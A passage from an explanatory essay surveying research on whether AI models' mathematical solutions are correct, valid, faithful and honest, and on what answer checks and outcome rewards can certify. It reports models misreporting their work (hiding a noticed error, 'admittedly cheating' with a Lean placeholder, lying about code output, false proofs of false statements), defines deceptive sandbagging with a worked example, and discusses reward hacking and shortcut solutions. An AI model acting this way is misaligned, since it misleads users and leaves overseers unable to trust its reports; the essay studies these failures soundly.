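The attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem. When it reported the result, a feature for "ends in 91" from that earlier calculation outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's output. Nothing in the graph indicated that the model had chosen to deceive.

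The deception features became active only after the model had written 491. The activation oracle then described the model as about to complete a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, the imagined user asked whether the model was sure about 491. So the false report probably began as an honest mistake and became dishonest when the model recognised the error but did not correct it.

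### How often models admit failure

Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus and found that the model admitted it could not solve the problem in 114 of them, or less than 7%. o3 made 109 of these admissions, though it still wrote a wrong proof more often than it admitted that it was stuck. The other five models in the corpus made only five admissions in total.

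The prompt asked for a full solution, which may have discouraged admissions. The figures also don't show how many of the other solutions were dishonest, because a model that does not notice its mistake has nothing to admit. Dekoninck and colleagues provide some evidence that this is common. They asked four models to judge proofs by themselves and by each other, and compared the verdicts with those of human judges:

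| Model acting as judge | Correct verdicts on its own proofs | Correct verdicts on the other models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 80.6–91.6% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 83.1–86.9% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 84.8–87.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 79.1–81.9% |

Three of the four models were worst at judging their own proofs. Some of the gaps were small, but o3 scored almost 8 percentage points lower on its own proofs than on any other model's. If a model is likely to accept its own mistakes even when asked to look for them, many of its false proofs are probably honest errors.

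Still, these models could often have recognised a bad proof if they had checked it. A model that presents an unchecked argument as a proof may be sincere in Williams's sense, but it falls short of accuracy. If it has doubts and doesn't mention them, it also overclaims. Dekoninck and colleagues' count can't distinguish these cases, because it records only what the solutions contain.

### Proofs of false statements

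A more direct test is to ask a model to prove something false. MathArena does this with BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 statements based on research papers from February to April 2026. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the researchers take a result from a paper's abstract and change it so that it must be false if the original is true. They might reverse an implication or restate a conjecture that the paper disproves.

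In elementary calculus, the true statement "every differentiable function is continuous" would become "every continuous function is differentiable". The absolute value function is a counterexample, because it is continuous but has a corner at zero.

The prompt asks the model to prove the false statement. The model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it, and fails if it claims to have a proof. A model judge decides whether the response passes. This task is much easier than grading a proof, and the judge was almost perfectly accurate in manual checks.

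The results below are from spring 2026. The middle column gives scores on a separate set of research questions with a definite answer.

| Model | Research questions answered correctly | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.2% | 13.7% |
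| Step 3.5 Flash | 45.0% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 was only 7 percentage points better than GPT-5.4 on the research questions but 34 points better on the false statements. Claude Opus 4.6 answered more research questions correctly than Step 3.5 Flash but claimed to prove more of the false statements. Mathematical ability therefore explains only part of the difference between models on the false statements.

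*Beyond Benchmarks* describes the false proofs as sycophantic, meaning that the models go along with what the user seems to want. That is plausible, since a request for a proof implies that the statement is true, but a model could also honestly misjudge a difficult claim. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could use MASK's method and ask the same model, in a new conversation, whether the statement is true. If it consistently answered no but still produced a proof on request, sycophancy would be the better explanation.

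The test also rewards caution, even when it is excessive. A model that refused to prove anything would score 100%, because every statement in the test is false. The middle column helps rule this out for GPT-5.5, although answering questions differs from writing proofs.

A model can also be wrong to doubt the problem. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialised in Lean proofs, had to prove a true theorem about prime ideals. It misinterpreted Lean's definition of the height of an ideal, reached a contradiction, and attributed this to the statement. The error was honest, and BrokenArXiv would have counted the same response as a success if the theorem had been false.

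### False claims of success

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also produced what Jiang and colleagues classify as conscious cheating. It had to prove in Lean that the automorphism group of D₈, the group of symmetries of a square, is isomorphic to D₈. In its reasoning, it proposed code consisting of little more than "sorry", which it called "admittedly cheating" but claimed met the requirements of the Lean problem.

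The model plainly recognised that it had not proved the theorem, so this wasn't an honest error. But the placeholder "sorry" is visible in the code, so anyone who knows Lean would be less misled by this than by Claude Opus 4's attempt at the false inequality, where the model decided not to tell the user what it had found. Jiang and colleagues' checks reject any proof that contains "sorry", so using it did not help the model pass. They report this as a single example and give no rate.

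Models also make false claims about their work outside mathematics. Anthropic employees who tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 before release reported cases of the models lying about the output of code. Newer models seem to report on code more honestly. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

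*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model rejected false premises in 80.0% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 76.0%. However, Opus 4.6 passed only 4.5% of MathArena's false-statement tests. The two tests use different questions, so both results can be right. A model may reject a false assumption in an ordinary question and still accept a false theorem from a research paper, either because it can't detect that the theorem is false or because the user asked for a proof.

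Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a developer's instructions to assert things it knows to be false, if it judges that doing so will cause little harm. When it can't look anything up, it also declines to answer factual questions less often than Claude Mythos 5, so it gives more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its overall score, which takes both into account, is slightly lower than Claude Mythos 5's.

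A model that declines to answer less often can still be honest. If it is 60% sure of an answer and writes that it is 60% sure, it is honest even when the answer is wrong. A count of correct, incorrect and declined answers doesn't show whether the model expressed its doubts.

The corresponding figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are hard to assess. OpenAI tested the model on an internal benchmark for hallucinations, which are confident false statements. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the system card gives "barely any details" about this evaluation and omits even the number of test questions. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a small improvement in the hallucination rate is due to chance.

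## Which properties can hold without the others, and what an answer check proves

A solution can have or lack each of the four properties, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Faithfulness comes in degrees, but a yes or no is enough here. Four short derivations for the divisor problem can illustrate all 16 combinations. Two end in the correct answer, 237, and two end in the incorrect answer, 60,671.

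| Derivation | How it goes | Final answer | Correct | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27,904 of the 32,768 subsets work, and 27,904/32,768 = 109/128 | 237 | Yes | Yes |
| Swapped counts | The same, except that ten divisors supposedly lack 3⁴ and twelve lack 5² | 237 | Yes | No |
| Nonempty reading | B is a random nonempty subset, so the probability is 27,904/32,767 | 60,671 | No | Yes |
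| Extra subtraction | The empty set comes off the 27,904, so the probability is 27,903/32,768 | 60,671 | No | No |

The problem allows B to be any subset, including the empty one. A solver who assumes B is nonempty has 32,767 equally likely subsets instead of 32,768. All 27,904 favourable subsets are nonempty, so the numerator doesn't change, and the fraction 27,904/32,767 is already in lowest terms. Given that misreading, every step follows. The extra subtraction leads to the same wrong total because it lowers the numerator by 1 instead of the denominator.

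A reader can judge correctness and validity from the problem and the text. Faithfulness and honesty also depend on what the model did and what it took to be true, so each text can have four kinds of history behind it. These histories are invented:

| Correct | Valid | Faithful | Honest | Derivation | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Standard | Worked the problem out this way and believed the result |
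| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Standard | Worked it out this way, came to doubt 237 for a bad reason, and called it certain |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Standard | Remembered 237 and offered the steps as a proof, which it believed |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Standard | Remembered 237 but told the user it had found the answer by counting |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Swapped counts | Mixed up the counts, used them and didn't notice |
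| Yes | No | Yes | No | Swapped counts | Noticed the mix-up afterwards but kept the false lines because the total was right |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Swapped counts | Remembered 237 and mixed up the counts in what it took to be a proof |
| Yes | No | No | No | Swapped counts | Remembered 237 and presented an argument it knew to be faulty as a proof |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nonempty reading | Misread the problem and reasoned well from there |
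| No | Yes | Yes | No | Nonempty reading | Noticed the misreading afterwards and submitted 60,671 anyway |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Nonempty reading | Remembered 60,671 from a page with the same misreading and believed the argument it wrote |
| No | Yes | No | No | Nonempty reading | Found 237 but adopted the misreading to give a worse answer |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Extra subtraction | Subtracted the empty set by mistake and believed the result |
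| No | No | Yes | No | Extra subtraction | Noticed the mistake afterwards and submitted 60,671 anyway |
| No | No | No | Yes | Extra subtraction | Remembered 60,671 from a faulty solution and believed the argument it wrote |
| No | No | No | No | Extra subtraction | Knew the answer was 237 but wrote an argument for the 60,671 that the user expected |

Any one property can fail while the other three hold. Only correctness fails when a model honestly misreads the problem, and only validity fails when it swaps the counts without noticing. Only faithfulness fails when it remembers 237 and then proves it, roughly as lecturers do when they look up a theorem and prove it for a class. Only honesty fails when the model solves the problem properly but hides a mistaken doubt, so a reader would find nothing wrong with the mathematics.

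Each property can also hold alone. Only correctness holds when a model recalls the correct answer, 237, and knowingly presents a faulty argument as a proof. Only faithfulness holds when a model's written reasoning shows exactly how it reached a wrong answer, and the model notices the mistake but doesn't disclose it. Only honesty holds when a model recalls a wrong answer, writes a faulty argument for it and sincerely believes that both are right.

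A derivation can be valid without being correct, faithful or honest when a model engages in what Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls deceptive sandbagging. This means intentionally giving a worse response while implying that it is the model's best. For example, a model that has found the answer 237 could sandbag by treating B as nonempty. Each step would follow, but the derivation would be unfaithful because it leaves out the decision to avoid 237.

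### What a sound derivation guarantees

Four of the sixteen combinations pair a valid derivation with a wrong answer, which is possible because a valid derivation can start from the wrong premises. If soundness replaces validity, these four combinations become impossible and twelve remain.

A sound derivation guarantees a correct final answer. It begins with what the problem states, and each step follows from these premises, earlier steps and accepted results. If those are true, each step is true as well, including the last, which is the final answer. This guarantee is the only strict entailment among the four properties.

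A valid proof guarantees a correct answer only under two conditions. The accepted results it uses must be true, since a proof that relies on a published theorem with an undiscovered mistake can have a false conclusion. The question must also have a definite answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, dropped a question about metal fatigue from their study because its answer depended on an assumed maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice.

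A sound argument guarantees a true answer, but that answer may still differ from the answer key, because the key can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective.

The entailment also means that a wrong answer proves the derivation unsound. A grader who sees 60,671 knows, without reading the steps, that the solver misread the problem, made an invalid step or miscopied the result. A right answer doesn't prove the derivation sound, because an unsound derivation can also reach a right answer.

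Yeadon and colleagues' results show how well this one-sided test can appear to work. Three models each solved 79 of the physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists and two models, one of which had also written some of the solutions, looked for the first false step, and the lead author settled disagreements:

| Solutions | Number | Verdict of an answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no false step | 130 | All pass |
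| Wrong answer | 83 | All fail |
| Right answer, at least one false step | 24 | All pass |

The answer check does not use the reasoning, but it catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and never rejects a clean one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on flawed and clean solutions, is 0.888. Eight models judged the solutions by reading the steps without the reference answer, and all scored lower. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.844.

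### When honesty requires faithfulness

Honesty doesn't guarantee faithfulness, but it nearly does when a model presents its text as a report of how it reached the answer. Suppose a model recalls the answer 237 without deriving it. If asked to prove that m + n = 237, it can honestly give the standard derivation, which counts subsets, because it is claiming only that the steps hold. If it gives the same text when asked how it got 237, it falsely claims to have counted subsets.

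A model that makes a false claim about how it got an answer may not know that the claim is false, in which case it is confabulating, not lying. An honest report is therefore sure to be faithful only if the model knows how it got the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably lacked this knowledge when it described carrying the 1. When the same model worked backwards from a user's suggested answer, Anthropic said its tools caught the model making up "fake reasoning". The tools showed that the stated reasoning was unfaithful, but "fake" suggests that the model also knew this, which is a further claim about honesty.

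A faithful report can be dishonest too. Suppose the network found 237 by counting subsets, but the model believes it remembered the number. If it then tries to impress the user by saying that it counted, its report is true but insincere.

Many requests, such as the AIME problem's instruction to find m + n, don't specify whether the solver should prove the answer or report how they found it. A student who copied 237 from a neighbour and then wrote out the standard steps would be cheating, because examiners take those steps as a record of the student's work. Readers of a book of solutions don't take the same steps as a record of how the author found the answer. Whether a model's reply is honest can therefore depend on which convention applies, and users and developers may not agree on one. The model can remove the doubt by adding that it remembers the answer and is supplying a proof.

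### Why an answer check certifies only correctness

Even if the answer key contains no mistakes and the grader always compares answers correctly, a pass proves only that the answer is correct.

The first premise is that an answer check is a function of the final answer alone. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, write a benchmark's usual score as 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, define an outcome reward in the same way. If a(x) is the final answer in output x, and g is the comparison with the key, then:

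check(x) = g(a(x))

The second premise is that two outputs can have the same final answer but differ in validity, faithfulness or honesty. The standard derivation and the one with swapped counts both end in 237, but only the standard one is valid. Two models can write the standard derivation word for word even if one counted the subsets and the other remembered the answer. Two models that both counted can write the same text even if one believes the result and the other hides a doubt.

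An answer check grades only the final answer. If outputs x and y have the same final answer, so that a(x) = a(y), then g(a(x)) = g(a(y)) for any grading function g, and both outputs get the same mark. An answer check therefore cannot distinguish a valid derivation from an invalid one, a faithful one from an unfaithful one, or an honest model from a dishonest one when their final answers match.

A more accurate grader doesn't remove this limitation, because the argument covers every possible g. A longer test doesn't either, because a score on a thousand problems depends only on the final answers and would stay the same if someone replaced all the derivations with gibberish. A grader that also reads the derivation is no longer an answer check, but it can do better.

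*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for programs that grade solutions, contains an even simpler example of the second premise. A model asked for the area of a circle with radius 2 used the circumference formula, 2πr. This happens to equal the area, πr², when r = 2, so the model got the right answer, 4π, and a grader that considered only the answer accepted the solution. With a radius of 3, the same mistake would have given 6π instead of 9π.

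DeepSeek, whose R1 model is a prominent example of training on final answers, accepts that correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write that a model can reach correct answers through "flawed logic or fortunate errors". Arkoudas and Batzoglou find it incongruous to judge mathematics by final answers, because mathematicians have valued proof over assertion since Euclid.

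For open problems, a check may not even prove correctness, because nobody has an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes two benchmarks that do without one by using problems whose answers are hard to find but easy for a computer to test. But a formula might match a numerical value to many decimal places and still be wrong, so formulas accepted in one of these benchmarks, HorizonMath, count as conjectures until someone proves them.

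### What a hard-to-guess answer is evidence for

An examiner who sees the correct answer, 237, will usually conclude that the student knew how to solve the problem. The argument above shows only that the answer doesn't prove this. The answer could still be very strong evidence, since hardly anyone would write 237 by luck.

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows how strong. Let α be the chance of a correct answer if the derivation is sound, and β the chance if it is not. Then:

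odds of soundness after a correct answer = odds before × α/β

A sound derivation always gives a correct answer, so α = 1. Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β for their own, similar notion of correct reasoning. Under that assumption, a correct answer is evidence of correct reasoning, but the strength of the evidence depends on β.

Suppose the odds that a model has a sound derivation are even before the check, and that a model without one can only guess at random. On a question with five options, β is 1/5, so a correct answer raises the odds to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. On an AIME problem, β is 1/1,000, so a correct answer raises the probability to 99.9%.

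But a model without a sound derivation can do more than guess. It may remember the answer, or make a mistake that doesn't affect it. Allowing more possible answers makes a lucky guess less likely, but it doesn't make a memory less accurate. The next table separates these explanations, using made-up chances for an AIME problem:

| What the model did | Chance before the check | Chance of a correct answer | Chance after a correct answer |
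|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned soundly and wrote those steps | 40% | 100% | 72.7% |
| Remembered the answer and wrote a sound derivation | 5% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Remembered the answer and wrote a flawed derivation | 5% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Made a mistake and wrote those steps | 10% | 50% | 9.1% |
| Failed to solve the problem and guessed | 40% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The correct answer almost rules out a guess, but it makes memory nearly twice as likely as before. The chance that the derivation is sound, which is the sum of the first two rows, rises from 45% to 82%. The examiner is right to be impressed, but making the answer even harder to guess would hardly help:

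| Chance that a guess is right | Chance that the model did not guess | Chance that the derivation is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.3% | 71.4% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 81.8% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9999% | 81.8% |

If the range of possible answers is large enough, the examiner can be practically certain that some reliable process or memory produced the right one. The chance of a sound derivation levels off at 82%, because the model may have remembered the answer or made mistakes that didn't affect it. The chance that the written steps record what the model did also levels off at 82% in this example.

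A correct AIME answer is 1,000 times more likely if the model calculated it than if it guessed, but no more likely than if it remembered it. Thirty correct answers therefore rule out guessing beyond reasonable doubt, but however many there are, they don't distinguish calculation from memory. New problems make memory less plausible, although the model can still reach correct answers through reasoning that contains unproved assumptions or mistakes that don't affect the answer.

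For example, Claude Opus 4.5 probably didn't reach 237 by luck in its original AIME reply, but the addition it presents as producing that number is wrong.

### How strong the evidence is in practice

The iGSM results provide one measurement of β. The model that Puduppully and colleagues trained on valid traces answered correctly in 27–31% of the cases where it did not write a valid trace, about twice the rate it would get by always answering 0.

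A large range of possible answers doesn't prevent this. Mang and colleagues found that the correct answer was among their small model's 64 most likely answers about as often on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas, intervals and functions, as on the AIME. Guessing should have succeeded much less often on OlympiadBench. For one AIME problem with the answer 809, the model's candidates included 675, 808, 1,012 and 1,350. The last two are too large to be AIME answers, so the model was evidently not just picking numbers in the permitted range and seems to have used some information about the problem.

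In Yeadon and colleagues' study, β depends on which errors count as flaws. If any false step makes a solution flawed, 24 of the 107 flawed solutions had the right answer, so β is 22%. Under this definition, a right answer raises the chance that a solution has no false step from 55% to 84%.

But the arguments didn't depend on most of these 24 errors. Eight occurred in explorations that the model abandoned or in steps it later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of them, the task was to count the values below 14 in a physical spectrum. The model wrongly argued that two of the values were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both are below 14 and the count was still right.

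If only failures of the main argument count, and every wrong answer involves one, β falls to 2 in 85, or about 2%. By this standard, 99% of the right answers had an adequate argument, which is close to what the examiner would expect. The figure is based on few cases, and the annotators could see the reference answers, so they may have overlooked subtle errors in solutions with correct answers. Ho and colleagues also found that most of o3-mini-high's correct FrontierMath solutions used no shortcut.

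Ren, Zhai and colleagues report less reassuring results. They looked for what they call solution hacking, in which a model replaces the step that a problem is meant to test with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching numerically. A panel of models judged 3,528 solutions to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Results for six of the eleven models show how much a correct answer changes the odds of a shortcut:

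| Model | Shortcuts among all solutions | Shortcuts among correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 44.1% |

For Qwen3.7-Max, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a correct answer was practically no evidence that the model had avoided a shortcut. It could still be evidence that the reasoning was sound, because the solutions without shortcuts include many failed attempts at a proper derivation.

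A shortcut can also be valid. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model calculated the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes until the product matched. Ren, Zhai and colleagues classify this as a hack because it replaces the expected number theory with a search. But the matching product proves that the six primes are right, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. The correct answer is excellent evidence of a reliable process here, though not of the process the problem was meant to test.

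The percentages are also uncertain. The panel agreed with expert labels on about three quarters of a sample of 300 solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts experts had identified and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren, Zhai and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in this sample, but false alarms could outnumber misses for a model that takes few shortcuts. If both error rates were the same for every model, the panel would overstate any true shortcut rate below about 30%. The false-alarm rate evidently varies, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems.

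Being told that an answer is correct can also make a grader less likely to find errors in the derivation. In another experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models solutions with wrong answers and falsely told them that those answers were known to be correct. The share of solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they received the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they received no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had identified the exact first error without seeing a reference answer, it accepted the same solution after being told that the solution's wrong answer was correct.

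## What other checks certify, and what training on answers does

An outcome reward is the same for a valid and an invalid derivation with the same final answer, but training on answers could still improve a model's reasoning. If valid derivations reach the right answer more often than invalid ones, rewarding right answers should make valid derivations more common. But the same reward reinforces any shortcut that reaches the right answer.

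### An early comparison on school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's grade-school problems. For outcome feedback, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right answer, over several rounds. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. Human raters then checked 200 right-answer solutions from each resulting model for major mistakes.

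| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Imitation, then outcome feedback | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |

The lower end of each range counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found a mistake, and the upper end if at least one did.

Models trained with outcome feedback and models trained by imitation gave similar numbers of wrong answers, but the outcome-trained models made more errors in the steps leading to right answers. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

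This doesn't show that outcome feedback damages reasoning, because the raters didn't examine the model's solutions from before that training. The model had also seen only five worked examples, while the imitating model had thousands of human solutions to copy. The last row comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Adding outcome feedback to the imitating model reduced its wrong answers by about 2 percentage points and barely changed its rate of wrong steps. The ranges also overlap.

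Uesato and colleagues found that a training signal based on answers can favour good steps if it comes through a model that reads the steps. They trained a scorer to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that the scorer could recognise a correct step more easily than it could work out the answer in advance. When they trained on the scorer's predictions instead of the answers, the share of right answers reached through wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. In both cases, the scorer also chose which solution to submit. They warn that this result may not carry over to other subjects, because in mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

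### Two arguments about the same reward

Wen and colleagues prove that outcome rewards favour valid reasoning if a valid derivation is more likely than an invalid one to end in the right answer (α > β in the earlier notation).

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to one problem. Forty are valid, and all of these have the right answer. Of the 60 invalid ones, 18 have the right answer too. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.58. The training program compares each solution with this average, so every right answer scores +0.42 and every wrong one −0.58. The average score is +0.42 for the valid solutions and 0.30 − 0.58 = −0.28 for the invalid ones. If p is the share of valid solutions, the general formulas are:

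- valid solutions: (1 − p)(α − β)
- invalid solutions: −p(α − β)

The usual algorithm also divides both scores by the standard deviation of the rewards, which doesn't change their signs. Training therefore makes valid derivations more likely on average.

The opposing argument is that the 18 invalid solutions with right answers also score +0.42 each. Mang and colleagues give the example of a model that simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes. The result, 1/4, is correct, so the reward reinforces the cancelling. Guo and colleagues call this reward hacking and add that it can spread, because developers use solutions written by existing models to train new ones.

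Both arguments can be right. If training replaced wrong answers with right ones but kept the ratio of 40 valid solutions to 18 lucky ones, the valid share would rise from 40% to 69%. It would then stop rising, because every solution would earn the same reward. Valid methods could still become more common if they work on more problems than the lucky errors do. But if the model has memorised the answers to its training problems, β approaches 1 and training stops favouring valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

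### What happens to validity

To test the theorem, Wen and colleagues had to address an apparent counterexample. Other researchers had found that models without outcome training caught up with trained ones when both had enough attempts at each problem. This suggested that training only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had.

Those researchers had used Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. With many attempts, luck can produce high scores. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses of whole numbers from 0 to 999 have about a 64% chance of including the right answer. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

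They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version given outcome training. The base model caught up with the trained one on the AIME when measured by Pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead by CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This included the 2025 AIME, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on a set with many physics problems.

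In their own training run, the share of right answers that were backed by correct reasoning rose slowly throughout. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

A model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning in these experiments. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But model graders often accept flawed proofs, and if this one was more lenient towards the trained model's style, that could explain part of the gap.

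Guo and colleagues found that only about half of the right answers by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had sound reasoning. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' results, which are about the direction of change. Guo and colleagues measured the models only after training, so the share could have been even lower before it.

*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports that outcome training made the steps of GSM8K solutions more consistent with one another, especially on problems the model had newly learned to solve. The paper notes, however, that steps can be locally consistent without forming a valid derivation.

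*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) reports that outcome training helped on one task and failed on another. The first task was to schedule as many non-overlapping activities as possible. Although the reward depended only on the answer, the chance of finding the exact list of activities within 256 attempts rose from 14% to 64%. The second task was to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. After a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short answers, and it remained poor at identifying the subsequence itself.

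*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the network's internal representations and concludes that outcome training improves behaviour by changing which outputs the model tends to produce, not how it represents arithmetic errors. This fits the view that training mostly selects among abilities a model already has, although selection alone could make valid derivations more frequent.

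### What happens to faithfulness and honesty

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, point out that training for accuracy doesn't reward a model for making its answer depend on its trace. The theorem about valid reasoning doesn't guarantee this dependence either, because a model can write a valid derivation without using it to reach its answer.

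*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measures this dependence before and after training. The researchers cut each trace after every token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer at that point with the probability after the full trace. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematical task. Dependence on the trace fell on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

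The researchers also removed the answer from each trace and asked another model to work out the answer from the rest, with and without the original question. If both attempts gave the same answer, they counted the trace as sufficient by itself. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. On matrix manipulation, for example, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to vague plans. Where the final trace was neither important nor sufficient, training the model to answer without a trace worked about as well, so the model probably never needed one for those tasks.

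The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar limit in tests of whether models acknowledge hints. Faithfulness rose at first under outcome training, then levelled off well short of full disclosure.

Developers can also directly reward a model for making its answer depend on its reasoning trace. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, adding rewards for important and sufficient traces improved both properties without reducing accuracy. But models may be able to exploit such a reward. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that choose actions instead of solving mathematical problems, found that a reward for depending on the trace did not improve faithfulness. One explanation it offers is that a model can come to depend on the presence of some reasoning text but not on its content.

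Liu, Williams-King and colleagues test for that loophole by replacing the trace with one of the same length from an unrelated task, such as a date calculation in place of a puzzle about binary digits. If the answer stays just as likely, the model needed some text but not the original trace in particular. The test identified models that the researchers had trained to ignore their traces.

Combining rewards can cause a different problem. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that when a reward for faithfulness was simply added to one for correctness, faithfulness improved slowly and correctness stopped improving.

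The basic problem for honesty is that an outcome reward gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a confident guess can only help. The reward also gives no extra credit for disclosing that an answer came from memory. In the triangle problem with the faulty key, it rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for writing 48 after the model had derived 24. This example shows how outcome training can encourage dishonesty, but not how often it does. Developers usually combine outcome training with other training that rewards honesty.

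### Rewarding the steps

A process reward scores the steps of a solution, either alone or along with the final answer. Uesato and colleagues trained a step scorer on human judgments of 1,560 solutions. When they used it to select among the imitating model's solutions, 3.5% of the selected solutions with right answers had a wrong step, compared with 11.4% with majority voting. The scorer trained only on answers did almost as well, at 4.4%.

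What the reward measures makes a large difference. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, rewarded a very small model for each calculation that matched one in the reference solution to a GSM8K problem. It answered 63.7% of the test problems correctly, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on outcome rewards. The paper's abstract credits process rewards with more valid steps too, but its results table has the opposite:

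| Training | Valid traces, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Outcome reward only | 18 |
| Process reward only | 10 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 27 |

The model with only process rewards wrote long traces with repetitions and contradictions. Matching individual calculations evidently didn't ensure that they formed an argument. With only 45 questions, the smaller differences could be chance. (The paper also reports a score called CoT-Pass@1, but this is just the share of right answers, unlike Wen and colleagues' measure of the same name.)

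A learned step scorer can fail in other ways. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a model trained on a fixed step scorer's scores stopped putting its answers in boxes, and its accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding an outcome reward did not prevent the collapse. According to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), step scores can reward fluent solutions with wrong answers. The paper's method uses step scores only to compare solutions with right answers to each other and solutions with wrong answers to each other, which improved accuracy on several benchmarks.

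Mang and colleagues use a marking scheme for each problem instead of a general step scorer. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the scheme, which might require the solution to prove a pattern for all cases or to check that a divisor isn't zero. A smaller model then reads the problem, the scheme and the whole solution and gives a reward from 0 to 10.

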